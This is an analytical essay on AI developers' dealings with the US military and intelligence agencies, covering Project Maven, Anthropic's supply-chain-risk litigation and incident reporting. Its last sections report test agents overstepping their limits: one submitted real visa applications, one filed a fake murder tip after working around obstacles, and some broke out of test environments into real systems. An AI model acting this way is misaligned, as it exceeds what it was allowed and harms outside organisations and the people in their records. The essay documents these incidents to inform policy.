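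Eleven of the 15 students who had heard about the area with 194 species said that the new area qualified, compared with none of the 15 who had heard about the area with 218. The new area had 179 species, which is closer to 194 than to 149, the count for the best of the rejected areas, but closer to 149 than to 218, so one nearby decision had moved the boundary of the category. The other 30 students read a slippery-slope argument that protecting the first area would lead to protecting the one with 179 species. They rated it 4 on average when the first area had 194 species and 2.6 when it had 218. In later experiments, Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011), in *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument*, again found that people think an argument stronger when the top and bottom of the slope are more alike.

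Something similar could happen in a developer's policy team. Once the team has classed software for shooting down drones as defensive, software for destroying the drones' launch sites could look closer to the boundary than before. But the students were sorting areas by a single number, in one sitting, with nothing at stake. Nobody can measure the distance between two military uses that way, and a company has lawyers and critics to point out a difference it would rather ignore. The experiments show that people can move a boundary without noticing, but not how often companies do so.

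A critic who argues that defensive hacking will lead to offensive hacking because the two are so alike probably objects to the defensive work itself, and should say so openly, as *Slippery Slope Arguments* recommends. *And the Next Thing You Know* (Anderson, 2025) cites research showing that how people judge a slippery slope argument depends partly on who makes it, which has no bearing on whether the slide will happen.

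### The arithmetic

Suppose a developer has made one concession, and four more steps would lead to the outcome it fears. If each step is 80 per cent likely once the previous one has happened, the chance of that outcome is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent. If each is 50 per cent likely, the chance is about 6 per cent. Two people can therefore agree on what the steps are and how bad the outcome would be, yet differ more than sixfold on how likely it is.

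The main dispute is about how likely each step is, given the ones before it. Nobody has good figures for this, because only a handful of companies have taken these steps, and most of them have taken each one only once.

The concession adds only the difference between the 41 per cent chance of the outcome and the chance that it would happen after a refusal. If the chance after a refusal is 30 per cent, because the agency could go to another supplier, the concession adds 11 percentage points. If the outcome would do 100 units of harm and the concession does 20 units of good, the expected extra harm is 11 units, so the concession is worth making. If the chance after a refusal is 10 per cent instead, the expected extra harm is 31 units and the developer should refuse.

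A series of steps can also look like a slippery slope when no step causes the next. For example, the world might be equally likely to be tense, with a war or an arms race, or calm. Each of the four steps might be 95 per cent likely in a tense world and 20 per cent likely in a calm one, with no step affecting the others. The chance of all four would then be about 41 per cent. Someone who didn't know which world they were in would give the first step a 58 per cent chance, the second 82 per cent once the first had happened, and the last two 92 and 94 per cent as each earlier step happened. These chances rise only because each step is further evidence that the world is tense, so a developer that refused the first step would not have prevented the rest.

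### From Project Maven to the classified networks

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to identify people, vehicles and buildings in drone footage, and Google supplied some of the software. When journalists revealed this in March 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to stop, and about a dozen resigned. Google said the contract was small and not for offensive use. But according to internal emails that leaked at the time, its staff expected the work to grow from about $15 million to $250 million a year, and to make other government business easier to get by helping Google obtain the security approvals it needed.

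In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the Maven contract, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. In October it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit those principles. If Maven started a slope, it first led away from military work, because the contract provoked opposition that had not existed before.

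Google had never ruled out all military work, and in December 2022 it won a share of a military cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. In February 2025 it removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance. By then it had a military customer that it might not want to disappoint. Employees who opposed such contracts had also lost influence, since Google fired dozens of workers in April 2024 after protests over a contract with the Israeli government. Their loss of influence fits Volokh's point about shifts in power, though nobody has shown that a larger protest would have saved the pledge.

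Other explanations for the change look at least as good. Google's executives cited global competition over AI and said that democracies should lead its development. Companies tend to give flattering reasons, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made defence work more respectable, Google's competitors were already doing it, and Trump had taken office two weeks earlier. A causal link from Maven to the 2025 change is conjecture, and the pledge Google made in between is evidence against it.

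Google's change may also have been right. *Slippery Slope Arguments* summarises the philosopher Thomas Douglas's argument that if people will later come to accept an outcome, that is some evidence that it is acceptable. Someone who believes the war in Ukraine showed why democracies need military AI would say Google had corrected a mistake. Douglas's argument is weaker when money could explain the change of mind, and Google stood to earn a good deal from military work.

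OpenAI's record looks more like a slope, because each step was fairly close to the one before but the last is a long way from the first. Until January 2024 its usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses. OpenAI then removed those words but kept a ban on developing or using weapons, and presented the new version as clearer. It was already working with the Pentagon's research agency on tools to secure open-source software, which few people would object to. In December 2024 it agreed to work with the weapons manufacturer Anduril on defences against drones, and by the following summer it had a Pentagon contract that covered "warfighting".

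OpenAI could hardly have signed that contract while its own policy forbade it, so removing the ban was necessary in a narrow sense. But removing it took only one edit, which OpenAI could have made just as easily in 2025. The edit may have been more a sign of where OpenAI was already heading than a cause of it.

Public dates can mislead too. The journalist Jack Poulson reports in his newsletter that Anthropic had worked with the CIA since at least late 2023. If he is right, Anthropic was dealing with intelligence agencies before OpenAI changed its policy, so that change cannot have started those dealings. Poulson also notes that OpenAI recruited Paul Nakasone, the former head of US Cyber Command, before winning a $3.5 million contract with that command. The order of events fits a shift in power inside OpenAI, but it doesn't show that Nakasone had anything to do with the contract.

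In July 2025 the Pentagon's digital and AI office announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025). Google had earlier dropped a pledge, OpenAI had dropped a ban, and Anthropic had made exceptions to its usage policy for some government agencies. xAI, founded in 2023, had made no comparable promise. If earlier concessions were the main cause of these contracts, one would expect xAI to have received one later than the others. The Pentagon's offer of large contracts to all four companies at once is a better explanation.

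The evidence linking the 2025 contracts to what followed is much stronger. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract records that the news site The Intercept obtained by suing the government. Under the contracts, the companies exchanged information with the Pentagon and built prototypes for uses from logistics to intelligence and combat. Those prototypes became the basis of the tools now running on the Pentagon's classified networks. This is a clear case of Volokh's cost mechanism, because the first contract paid for what the next one needed.

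Early in 2026 the Pentagon asked to extend the deals to classified networks. Google and OpenAI updated their contracts and Anthropic refused, according to Punto Informatico's *Il Pentagono vuole un modello più permissivo da OpenAI*. Three cases are too few to estimate how likely a developer is to agree to the next step, but Anthropic's refusal at least shows that a developer can stop after a large first contract.

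The most disputed record of the next step is a document, published by The Intercept (2026), in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI for models with "minimal refusal rates". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, took this to mean a model with few safeguards or none. OpenAI said that the document was an early draft, that it had rejected the wording, and that its signed contract doesn't contain it. The Pentagon also denied that the phrase is in any active contract, but one of its lawyers had earlier confirmed the document and then withdrew the confirmation, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing on the document marks it as a draft.

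The request could be innocent, since an officer planning ammunition deliveries can't use a chatbot that refuses to discuss ammunition. But it doesn't specify which refusals the Pentagon wanted removed, and the same words would cover a model that helps choose targets. Either way, the document is evidence that a customer with one contract asked for more. OpenAI has not published the full contract, so whether it gave in is unproven. If its account is true, OpenAI turned down the next request and kept the customer, which the slippery-slope argument predicts a developer in its position will fail to do.

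### The slope of refusal

Hugh LaFollette (2005) complains in *Living on a Slippery Slope* that slippery-slope arguments mostly defend whatever people are already doing. The largest American developers already deal with security agencies, so a warning about the consequences of refusing defends the usual practice, and it should meet the same standard of proof as a warning about the consequences of engaging.

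Google's experience suggests that one refusal can lead to another. Four months after it gave up Maven, it dropped its bid for the Pentagon's cloud contract, citing its new principles as one reason. It also lacked some of the security approvals the work required. Someone who thinks the Pentagon needs good software would count that as slippage. But Google was back in the Pentagon's cloud programme four years later.

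A developer that refuses to work with an agency may lose the chance to improve how the agency uses AI. For example, the Pentagon's 2025 contracts call for "risk forecasting", in which the companies predict what could go wrong with their coming models, according to a passage of Biddle's article reproduced by the AI Now Institute (2026). Khlaaf doubts that the developers are any good at such forecasts. No public example shows the Pentagon changing its plans because of one, and officials have been reluctant to discuss even the ordinary testing of these models. Jack Shanahan, who ran an earlier Pentagon AI centre, told DefenseScoop that officials should have acknowledged more plainly that they were working with the four companies to understand their methods.

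People with ties to Google still seem to have had a part in discussions of military AI after the company left Maven. An advisory board led by its former chairman, Eric Schmidt, proposed ethical principles for military AI in 2019, and the Pentagon adopted a version of them the next year. Schmidt favoured working with the military, so he wasn't speaking for the staff who had protested. Still, nobody has shown that Google had less influence over military AI after it left than it would have had as a contractor, so the claim that refusal reduces a company's influence is mostly conjecture.

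**Less careful suppliers.** There is good evidence that other companies step in when one refuses. Palantir, a software company with no policy against weapons work, took on much of Maven, and in 2024 the Pentagon gave it a Maven contract worth up to $480 million. By 1 May 2026, after Anthropic's refusal, the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies to use their technology on classified systems, according to Senator Warren's office's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026). But OpenAI, Google and xAI (by then part of SpaceX) already had Pentagon contracts before Anthropic refused, so its refusal did not bring them in, and it is unknown whether it brought in any of the others.

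It is much harder to say whether the replacements are less careful. Punto Informatico reports that the latest public version of OpenAI's contract bans using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for controlling autonomous weapons. Large parts of the contract are redacted, and Senator Elizabeth Warren complains that the Pentagon has released no meaningful information about safeguards in any of the agreements. Suppose replacement is 90 per cent likely, the replacement is less careful half the time, and that carelessness leads to extra abuse half the time. The chance of all three happening is then 22.5 per cent. The record supports a high figure for replacement, but the other two figures are guesses. George's case raised the moral question of whether a developer may do the work itself to keep a careless rival out.

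The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them before others. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use it to make Anthropic give up its limits on military use, but instead labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The threat shows that refusal can provoke an attempt at compulsion. It is unclear what the government could have achieved under the Act, because lawyers disagree about whether it can force a company to make something it doesn't already sell, such as a version of its model without those limits.

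The White House memorandum is better evidence of a lasting effect. Trump signed it a few months after the threat, and it bars every supplier, not only Anthropic, from blocking or disabling a system. The timing and wording suggest that the quarrel with Anthropic influenced the rule, but officials who want control over military software might have written the same rule without it.

The threat of compulsion may result from engagement as much as from refusal. Anthropic had offered its models for classified work through Palantir since November 2024, and the Pentagon had come to rely on them. Without that reliance, officials would have had less to lose from Anthropic's limits and less reason to threaten the company. A developer that never engaged might therefore be safer from compulsion than one that engaged and then objected. That protection probably shrinks as models improve, because a government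 that badly wants the best hacking model has a reason to compel its developer even if the two have never done business.

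## What happened when a developer refused to lift its limits?

Anthropic had already engaged with the American military when it refused to drop two use restrictions, and in early 2026 the government tried to cut it off from all federal work. Anthropic has since won one lawsuit over this and lost another. Most of the undisputed facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company.

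### The contract before the quarrel

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had Claude Gov, versions of the model that Anthropic built for national security customers and supplied through partner companies. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 it awarded the company one of its contracts worth up to $200 million.

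Anthropic's restrictions on the military were already loose. By January 2026, its policy for the Pentagon allowed users to analyse foreign intelligence, do some kinds of intelligence collection and carry out offensive cyber operations. The policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks people without a human decision.

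Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit. It could not see what Pentagon staff asked the model. Claude Gov included a monitor that scored each request for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not block anything. If an officer had used Claude to search millions of Americans' phone records, Anthropic would probably have learned of it through the press, if at all.

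### The demand and the two refusals

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, so the demand applied to the whole industry.

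Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the company's reasons in emails to Emil Michael, the undersecretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for use in weapons, where a mistake could kill the wrong people. He also argued that Congress had written the existing surveillance laws before AI changed what was possible. For example, an agency can lawfully buy records of where people's phones have been. A human analyst could follow a few hundred of those people, but a model could write a profile of every one, without any new law authorizing the change.

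Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

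The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and gave the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

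On 3 March Hegseth made the formal determinations under two laws that let him exclude risky suppliers. One was 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which covers the military's most sensitive computer systems. The other was the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). The morning after Hegseth signed the determinations, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

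The punishment extended well beyond the Pentagon. The Treasury and the State Department began removing Claude. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had helped Anthropic build its nuclear classifier, told its teams to pause work that used the company's models and sent Anthropic stop-work orders. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that the measures could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in revenue in 2026. Its Pentagon contract had been worth at most $100 million a year, so the measures threatened at least twenty times that much revenue.

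### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's action against Anthropic, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026). It then published part of the contract, which allows the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic had refused that wording. The contract says the models will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. After public criticism, OpenAI announced an added clause against intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. It said the NSA and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies would need a further agreement before they could use its models.

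OpenAI's weapons clause is weaker than Anthropic's because it refers to a policy that the Pentagon writes. That policy requires commanders to exercise "appropriate" human judgement over the use of force, but it does not prohibit autonomous weapons. OpenAI says its contract holds the Pentagon to the rules as they stood at signing, but the published sentence on weapons contains no such date.

OpenAI's means of enforcement look stronger, though. It said that its models would run only in the cloud, with its own safety filters, and that its security-cleared engineers would be involved. That would give it some chance of noticing a breach, which Anthropic didn't have. OpenAI argued that its deal therefore had more safeguards than Anthropic's. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater". He was an angry competitor, but outsiders can't judge who is right while large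 parts of the contract are secret.

OpenAI also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every developer and said Anthropic should not be labelled a supply-chain risk. It is unknown whether Anthropic could have obtained those terms or would have accepted them.

### The government's case

The government's main fear was that a supplier could limit or refuse a function during an operation. Suppose dozens of drones are approaching a warship, too many for the crew to pick targets by hand, and the ship's software may not fire without a human decision. The captain needs an exception within seconds, and no navy could accept having to call the supplier for one. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception.

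A model can also refuse requests on its own, and nobody can inspect it to find every request it will refuse. In 2025 Claude refused some questions from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, whose scientists have good reasons to ask about dangerous germs. A similar refusal in combat could get soldiers killed. Fortune reports that Justice Department lawyers told Lin these models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to evaluate as it would hardware.

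Michael set out the rest of the case in a four-page memo to Hegseth. He wrote that Anthropic wanted an "operational veto" and could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle. He added that the company had grown more hostile in the press, and that its leaders had questioned Claude's use in a military operation that the contract clearly permitted. He concluded that the Pentagon could no longer trust Anthropic.

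In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) makes the case without alleging sabotage. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects that a supplier of essential software creates uncertainty in operations if it keeps control over lawful military uses, whatever its motives. This version of the argument is better because it doesn't assume that Anthropic would betray American soldiers.

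### Anthropic's case

Anthropic answered that it could not do what Michael feared, because its staff cannot alter or shut down a copy of Claude once it is on a military system, and the copy doesn't change on its own. To change its behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The government offered no evidence against this, dropped the claim about secret access, and conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect.

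The company also responded to the particular incidents. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in the military operation, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the February ultimatum expired that the company had no objection.

Anthropic's main argument was that the Pentagon could have bought a different model, and Amodei had offered several times to help it switch suppliers. The company said the government had instead punished it for its position in a contract negotiation and for explaining that position publicly. The government's conduct supported this. In a single meeting, Hegseth had threatened both to declare Claude essential to national security and to declare it a danger to national security, and the Pentagon planned to keep using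 Claude for six more months despite the supposed danger.

These answers refute the sabotage theory but do less to address the worry about reliability. A model that cannot change on its own can still refuse an order, and it will keep refusing until somebody replaces it. But that is true of every developer's model, and the Pentagon's later request to OpenAI for fewer refusals suggests that it knew this. The sensible remedies are to test a model on the tasks it will have to do and to buy another if it fails. An analysis in Lawfare reached a similar view in the days after Hegseth's announcement. It accepted that Claude raised real concerns about reliability but found that the designation went further than the law allowed.

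### The California ruling

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. In California, Judge Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled on 27 August that they were unlawful.

Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system. Congress passed it in 2010, fearing that foreign spies or other hostile suppliers would hide malicious code in equipment the Pentagon bought. Lin held that the law targets covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly for months. The law also requires the secretary to determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and to tell Congress which ones he considered. Hegseth's letters to Congress discussed none, not even the obvious one of ending the contract.

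For its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that it had spoken on a protected subject, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government then had to prove that it would have responded the same way without the speech, and Lin found that it had not. Michael's memo listed Anthropic's statements to the press among the reasons the company's risk had risen, and Hegseth had accused it of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. A short conversation could have corrected Michael's mistake about how Claude works.

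According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Hegseth made his threat on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and tied it to the contract term. That counts against the court's finding on speech. Amodei had already published an essay and given an interview on the subject, so speech may still have been part of the motive. But Hegseth had demanded the same term from the whole industry in January, and he might well have punished a company that refused it in silence. He seems much less likely to have announced a boycott of such a company by every military contractor, a step his lawyers later conceded no statute authorised.

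### The D.C. Circuit ruling and the dissent

The appeals court in Washington was less sympathetic, and on 8 April it declined to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against courts managing how the military gets AI during a war. The court upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one.

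FASCSA defines risk more broadly, covering the chance that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that the last phrase must mean hostile manipulation because it ends a list of hostile acts. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, disagreed. The wording gives them some support, since Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item on the list. On their reading, a supplier can be a risk because of how it trains its product, even if it means no harm and can't access the product after delivery. Mondaq's account for contractors concludes that ordinary safety training and contractual use restrictions can now count as manipulation if they might deny the government a function it needs.

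The majority found enough evidence that Claude was such a risk. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority relied on Claude's refusals at one agency and on Anthropic's claim that a possible military operation would violate its terms. Lin, however, had described the second incident as an executive's question that led to no action. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the majority considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

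The majority also found "no causal connection" between Anthropic's public advocacy and the designation. In its view, Hegseth acted because the company had refused a contract term he thought essential. It excused the lack of advance notice partly because the war with Iran had begun within days of the dispute. Katsas wrote that balancing the competing risks was up to the president and the secretary (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

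Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Steptoe, she would have found the designation unlawful because she read FASCSA as requiring the same malicious intent as section 3252, and nobody had shown such intent. She had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" at the May hearing, which Bloomberg Government covered in *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

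Her reading keeps the law within sensible bounds. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether, under the majority's reading, a cloud company becomes a supply-chain risk by saying that it will cut off a customer who doesn't pay. A shipping company that won't send its staff into a war zone without protection might be one too. Congress probably had neither in mind when it passed a law about supply-chain security. The majority could reply that the secretary still has to show a national security risk, but it gave him so much deference that this requirement may exclude few cases.

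| | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What the judges reviewed | The section 3252 designation, both social media posts and the agencies' responses | The FASCSA designation |
| Who can pose the risk? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the law require hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| Why did Hegseth act? | Largely to punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
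| Did the lack of advance notice make the action unlawful? | Yes | No |
| Outcome | Permanent injunction | Designation stands |

The two courts cannot both be right about why Hegseth signed two designations on the same day. They could both be right about the statutes, since Congress used different words in each, and the D.C. majority did not dispute Lin's finding that Anthropic had no bad motive. The courts differed partly because they reviewed different actions. Lin had to explain a government-wide ban and a boycott, which look like punishment, while the D.C. judges reviewed only an exclusion from Pentagon supply chains, which looks more like a purchasing decision. Even so, "no causal connection" is hard to reconcile with a memo that lists hostile press statements among its reasons. The majority's argument would have been stronger if it had said that Hegseth would have excluded Anthropic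 anyway.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and the court had not decided as of mid-November. Such requests usually fail, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks this one has a better chance than most because of the dissent and the conflict with California. The National Law Review advises contractors to treat the FASCSA designation as in force in the meantime. The designation applies to work for the Pentagon, so a contractor may be unable to use Claude to design a missile part but can still use it for unrelated office work. In October, Steptoe noted that the Pentagon had not yet posted the formal order it needs to apply the exclusion broadly.

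### How much bargaining power did Anthropic have?

Anthropic had bargaining power because the government wanted its model, and the clearest evidence is how quickly officials came back. Trump wrote on 27 February that "we don't need it, we don't want it". On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would supply Mythos for defensive work, and ten days later Amodei was discussing opportunities for collaboration with senior White House officials. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited news reports from around that time that the NSA and NASA were starting to use the model. The NSA has kept using Anthropic's models under the exceptions it obtained.

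Lin's order of 26 March also helped by lifting Trump's ban, which let agencies use Claude again. But it did not require them to, and it does not explain why the White House was interested in Mythos in particular.

This power had clear limits. Anthropic never got the Pentagon to accept its two restrictions in the new contract, although Michael's email suggests that a compromise was near. The Pentagon could turn to other suppliers and had eight agreements for its classified networks by May. It is unclear whether the NSA's exceptions preserve the restrictions, and if they don't, Anthropic kept a customer by giving up the restrictions it had fought for.

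Neither court gave developers a right to sell their models with restrictions. Lin said that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers, so under her ruling a developer that refuses a term may lose the contract but should not face a campaign against the rest of its business. Under the D.C. ruling, the restriction itself can justify excluding the developer from Pentagon work, including as another company's subcontractor, which makes refusal more expensive. If refusing a term would certainly lose a developer a $100 million contract and carry a one in four chance of losing $2 billion of other business, the expected loss is $600 million. A company as large as Anthropic could survive that, but a small one might have to accept the term.

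Trade associations representing government contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without warning or findings. The designation will have strengthened the Pentagon's bargaining position if some developers now accept terms they would once have fought, even if Anthropic eventually gets it overturned. Nobody outside those negotiations would know, because there would be no court case to put the concessions on record.

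Anthropic's case alone can't show how often refusal brings punishment. Google gave up its work on Project Maven in 2018, also under Trump, and no defence secretary called it a supply-chain risk. Unlike Google, Anthropic already had models on classified systems, argued with the Pentagon in public, and faced officials who disliked its politics. Any of these differences might explain the harsher response. Another developer might have fared worse than Anthropic if its model had been less useful, or better if its quarrel had been less public.

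The case also does not show whether the two restrictions protected anyone. Lin's account mentions no planned operation that either restriction would have stopped, and Anthropic had no way to see such plans. The Pentagon may have objected only because it did not want a supplier to set rules for it, or it may have had a use in mind that the restrictions would have blocked. Anthropic did not know which when it had to decide whether to risk billions of dollars.

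## Should developers report incidents and dangerous users to security agencies?

On 9 October 2026 the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI, told developers that notifying others of incidents and repairing the damage "is not optional". The task force's chair, Jay Clayton, also heads the American intelligence agencies as Director of National Intelligence. Safety engineers in other industries have long wanted such reports, because companies can learn from each other's near misses. Developers face harder questions about who should receive the reports and what the recipient may do with them.

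### Twenty visa applications and a false murder tip

Anthropic had found the incidents that prompted the demand in its own tests. In one, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a visa application. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead, as Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. It did so once in May and 19 times in August, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. All 20 applications were incomplete, so the department had not processed them.

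The other incident involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had set to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and perform them. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia website that collects tips about unsolved murders. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports that the model wrote "I may have information regarding this case" in the form and left the name and contact fields empty. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

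Neither incident did much damage. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. The same behaviour would be far more dangerous in a model with access to a bank's payment system.

Philadelphia's police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting a fake murder tip from an Anthropic model "unacceptable". The dates in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) show that Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip, on 28 September, and nine more to tell the police. A rule requiring notice within 24 hours of discovery would have shortened the 81-day delay by only eight days. Such a rule also gives developers a reason not to look very hard, since the deadline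 depends on when they discover an incident. A reporting duty therefore needs to come with a duty to keep and check records of what models do during tests.

### What force the demand has

No federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents to the government, and bills to create such a duty have stalled in Congress, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*. The White House accord sets no deadlines for reports, and the task force is not a regulator. According to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, the task force warned in its statement that late notice and poor repairs would "not be tolerated" and said companies should cooperate fully with federal and state law enforcement. Even without a stated penalty, developers have reasons to take the demand seriously. Andrew Ferguson, one of the task force's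 four leaders, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies over unsafe or deceptive products without any new law. The government's treatment of Anthropic earlier in the year also showed how much damage officials can do to a company through contracts alone.

The task force asked for reports in its statement, but the wording may have discouraged them. The task force described what Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". Fraud normally requires intent to deceive, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that Anthropic had any. A cautious lawyer reading that description would advise the next developer to say as little as possible.

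Since then the task force has mostly worked on how to get reports. Stan reports that it adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, but discussed no new laws or rules at that meeting. Two days later Clayton pointed to the visa applications as a reason to consider mandatory reporting. MeriTalk (2026) quotes him as saying of AI systems that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." On 12 November Emil Michael, who is building the reporting system, told the task force about progress on national standards.

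By then officials were offering incentives as well as warnings. At the November meeting they urged government agencies to limit legal liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months, but accounts of who would benefit conflict:

- Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, presents the relief as a way to get AI companies to report serious incidents.
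- Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes relief for companies whose reasonable defences an AI-driven attack has overwhelmed.
- LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) says it would cover AI companies whose own models carry out attacks.

CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that the official statement concerned operators of critical infrastructure, which supports Geller's version. A hospital that was hacked despite sensible protection has a good claim to leniency, much stronger than that of the developer whose agent did the hacking. Until officials publish the terms, a developer can't count on any protection for what it reports.

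### What late notice costs the people affected

The case for reporting is strongest when a model has entered somebody else's system. One of OpenAI's agents got access to an Australian portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI was late to give notice. Until a developer reports such access, the people who run the portal have no particular reason to search their records for it, and they may delete those records. They also can't fix the security gap the agent used, which a criminal might find next. If the agent has seen anyone's medical details, that person doesn't know to watch for misuse.

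Late notice also leaves the affected organisation dependent on the developer's account of what happened. To find out how serious the incident was, the developer and the portal's operator usually have to compare the developer's records of what its agent did with the operator's records of what the portal contained. This gets harder each week.

Developers other than OpenAI were slow too. CNA reports that developers often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months afterwards, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them.

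Disclosing an incident promptly can also help companies that had no part in it. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that a review of its own test transcripts had found three cases in which Claude got into real organisations' systems, and urged other developers to do similar reviews. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, point out that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed the incidents that came to light at other companies after OpenAI's announcement.

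None of this required a security agency. The operator of the Medicare portal needed to hear from OpenAI, and the other developers could learn from a public announcement. Anthropic arranged for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate Anthropic's three breaches independently. According to Anthropic, the agreement lets METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with it. But Anthropic chose the investigator and must consent to any extension beyond the first eight weeks, so the arrangement is weaker than an official inquiry that can demand documents.

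In September, OpenAI introduced its own framework for publishing cases in which its models misbehave, along with six new cases (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). This is better than publishing nothing, but a developer that writes its own rules also decides which incidents they cover.

An intelligence agency can help more when a foreign service may have caused the incident, or when the same weakness exists in government systems that the developer can't see, because the agency can then act on the report in a way that nobody else can.

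### Where a report can go

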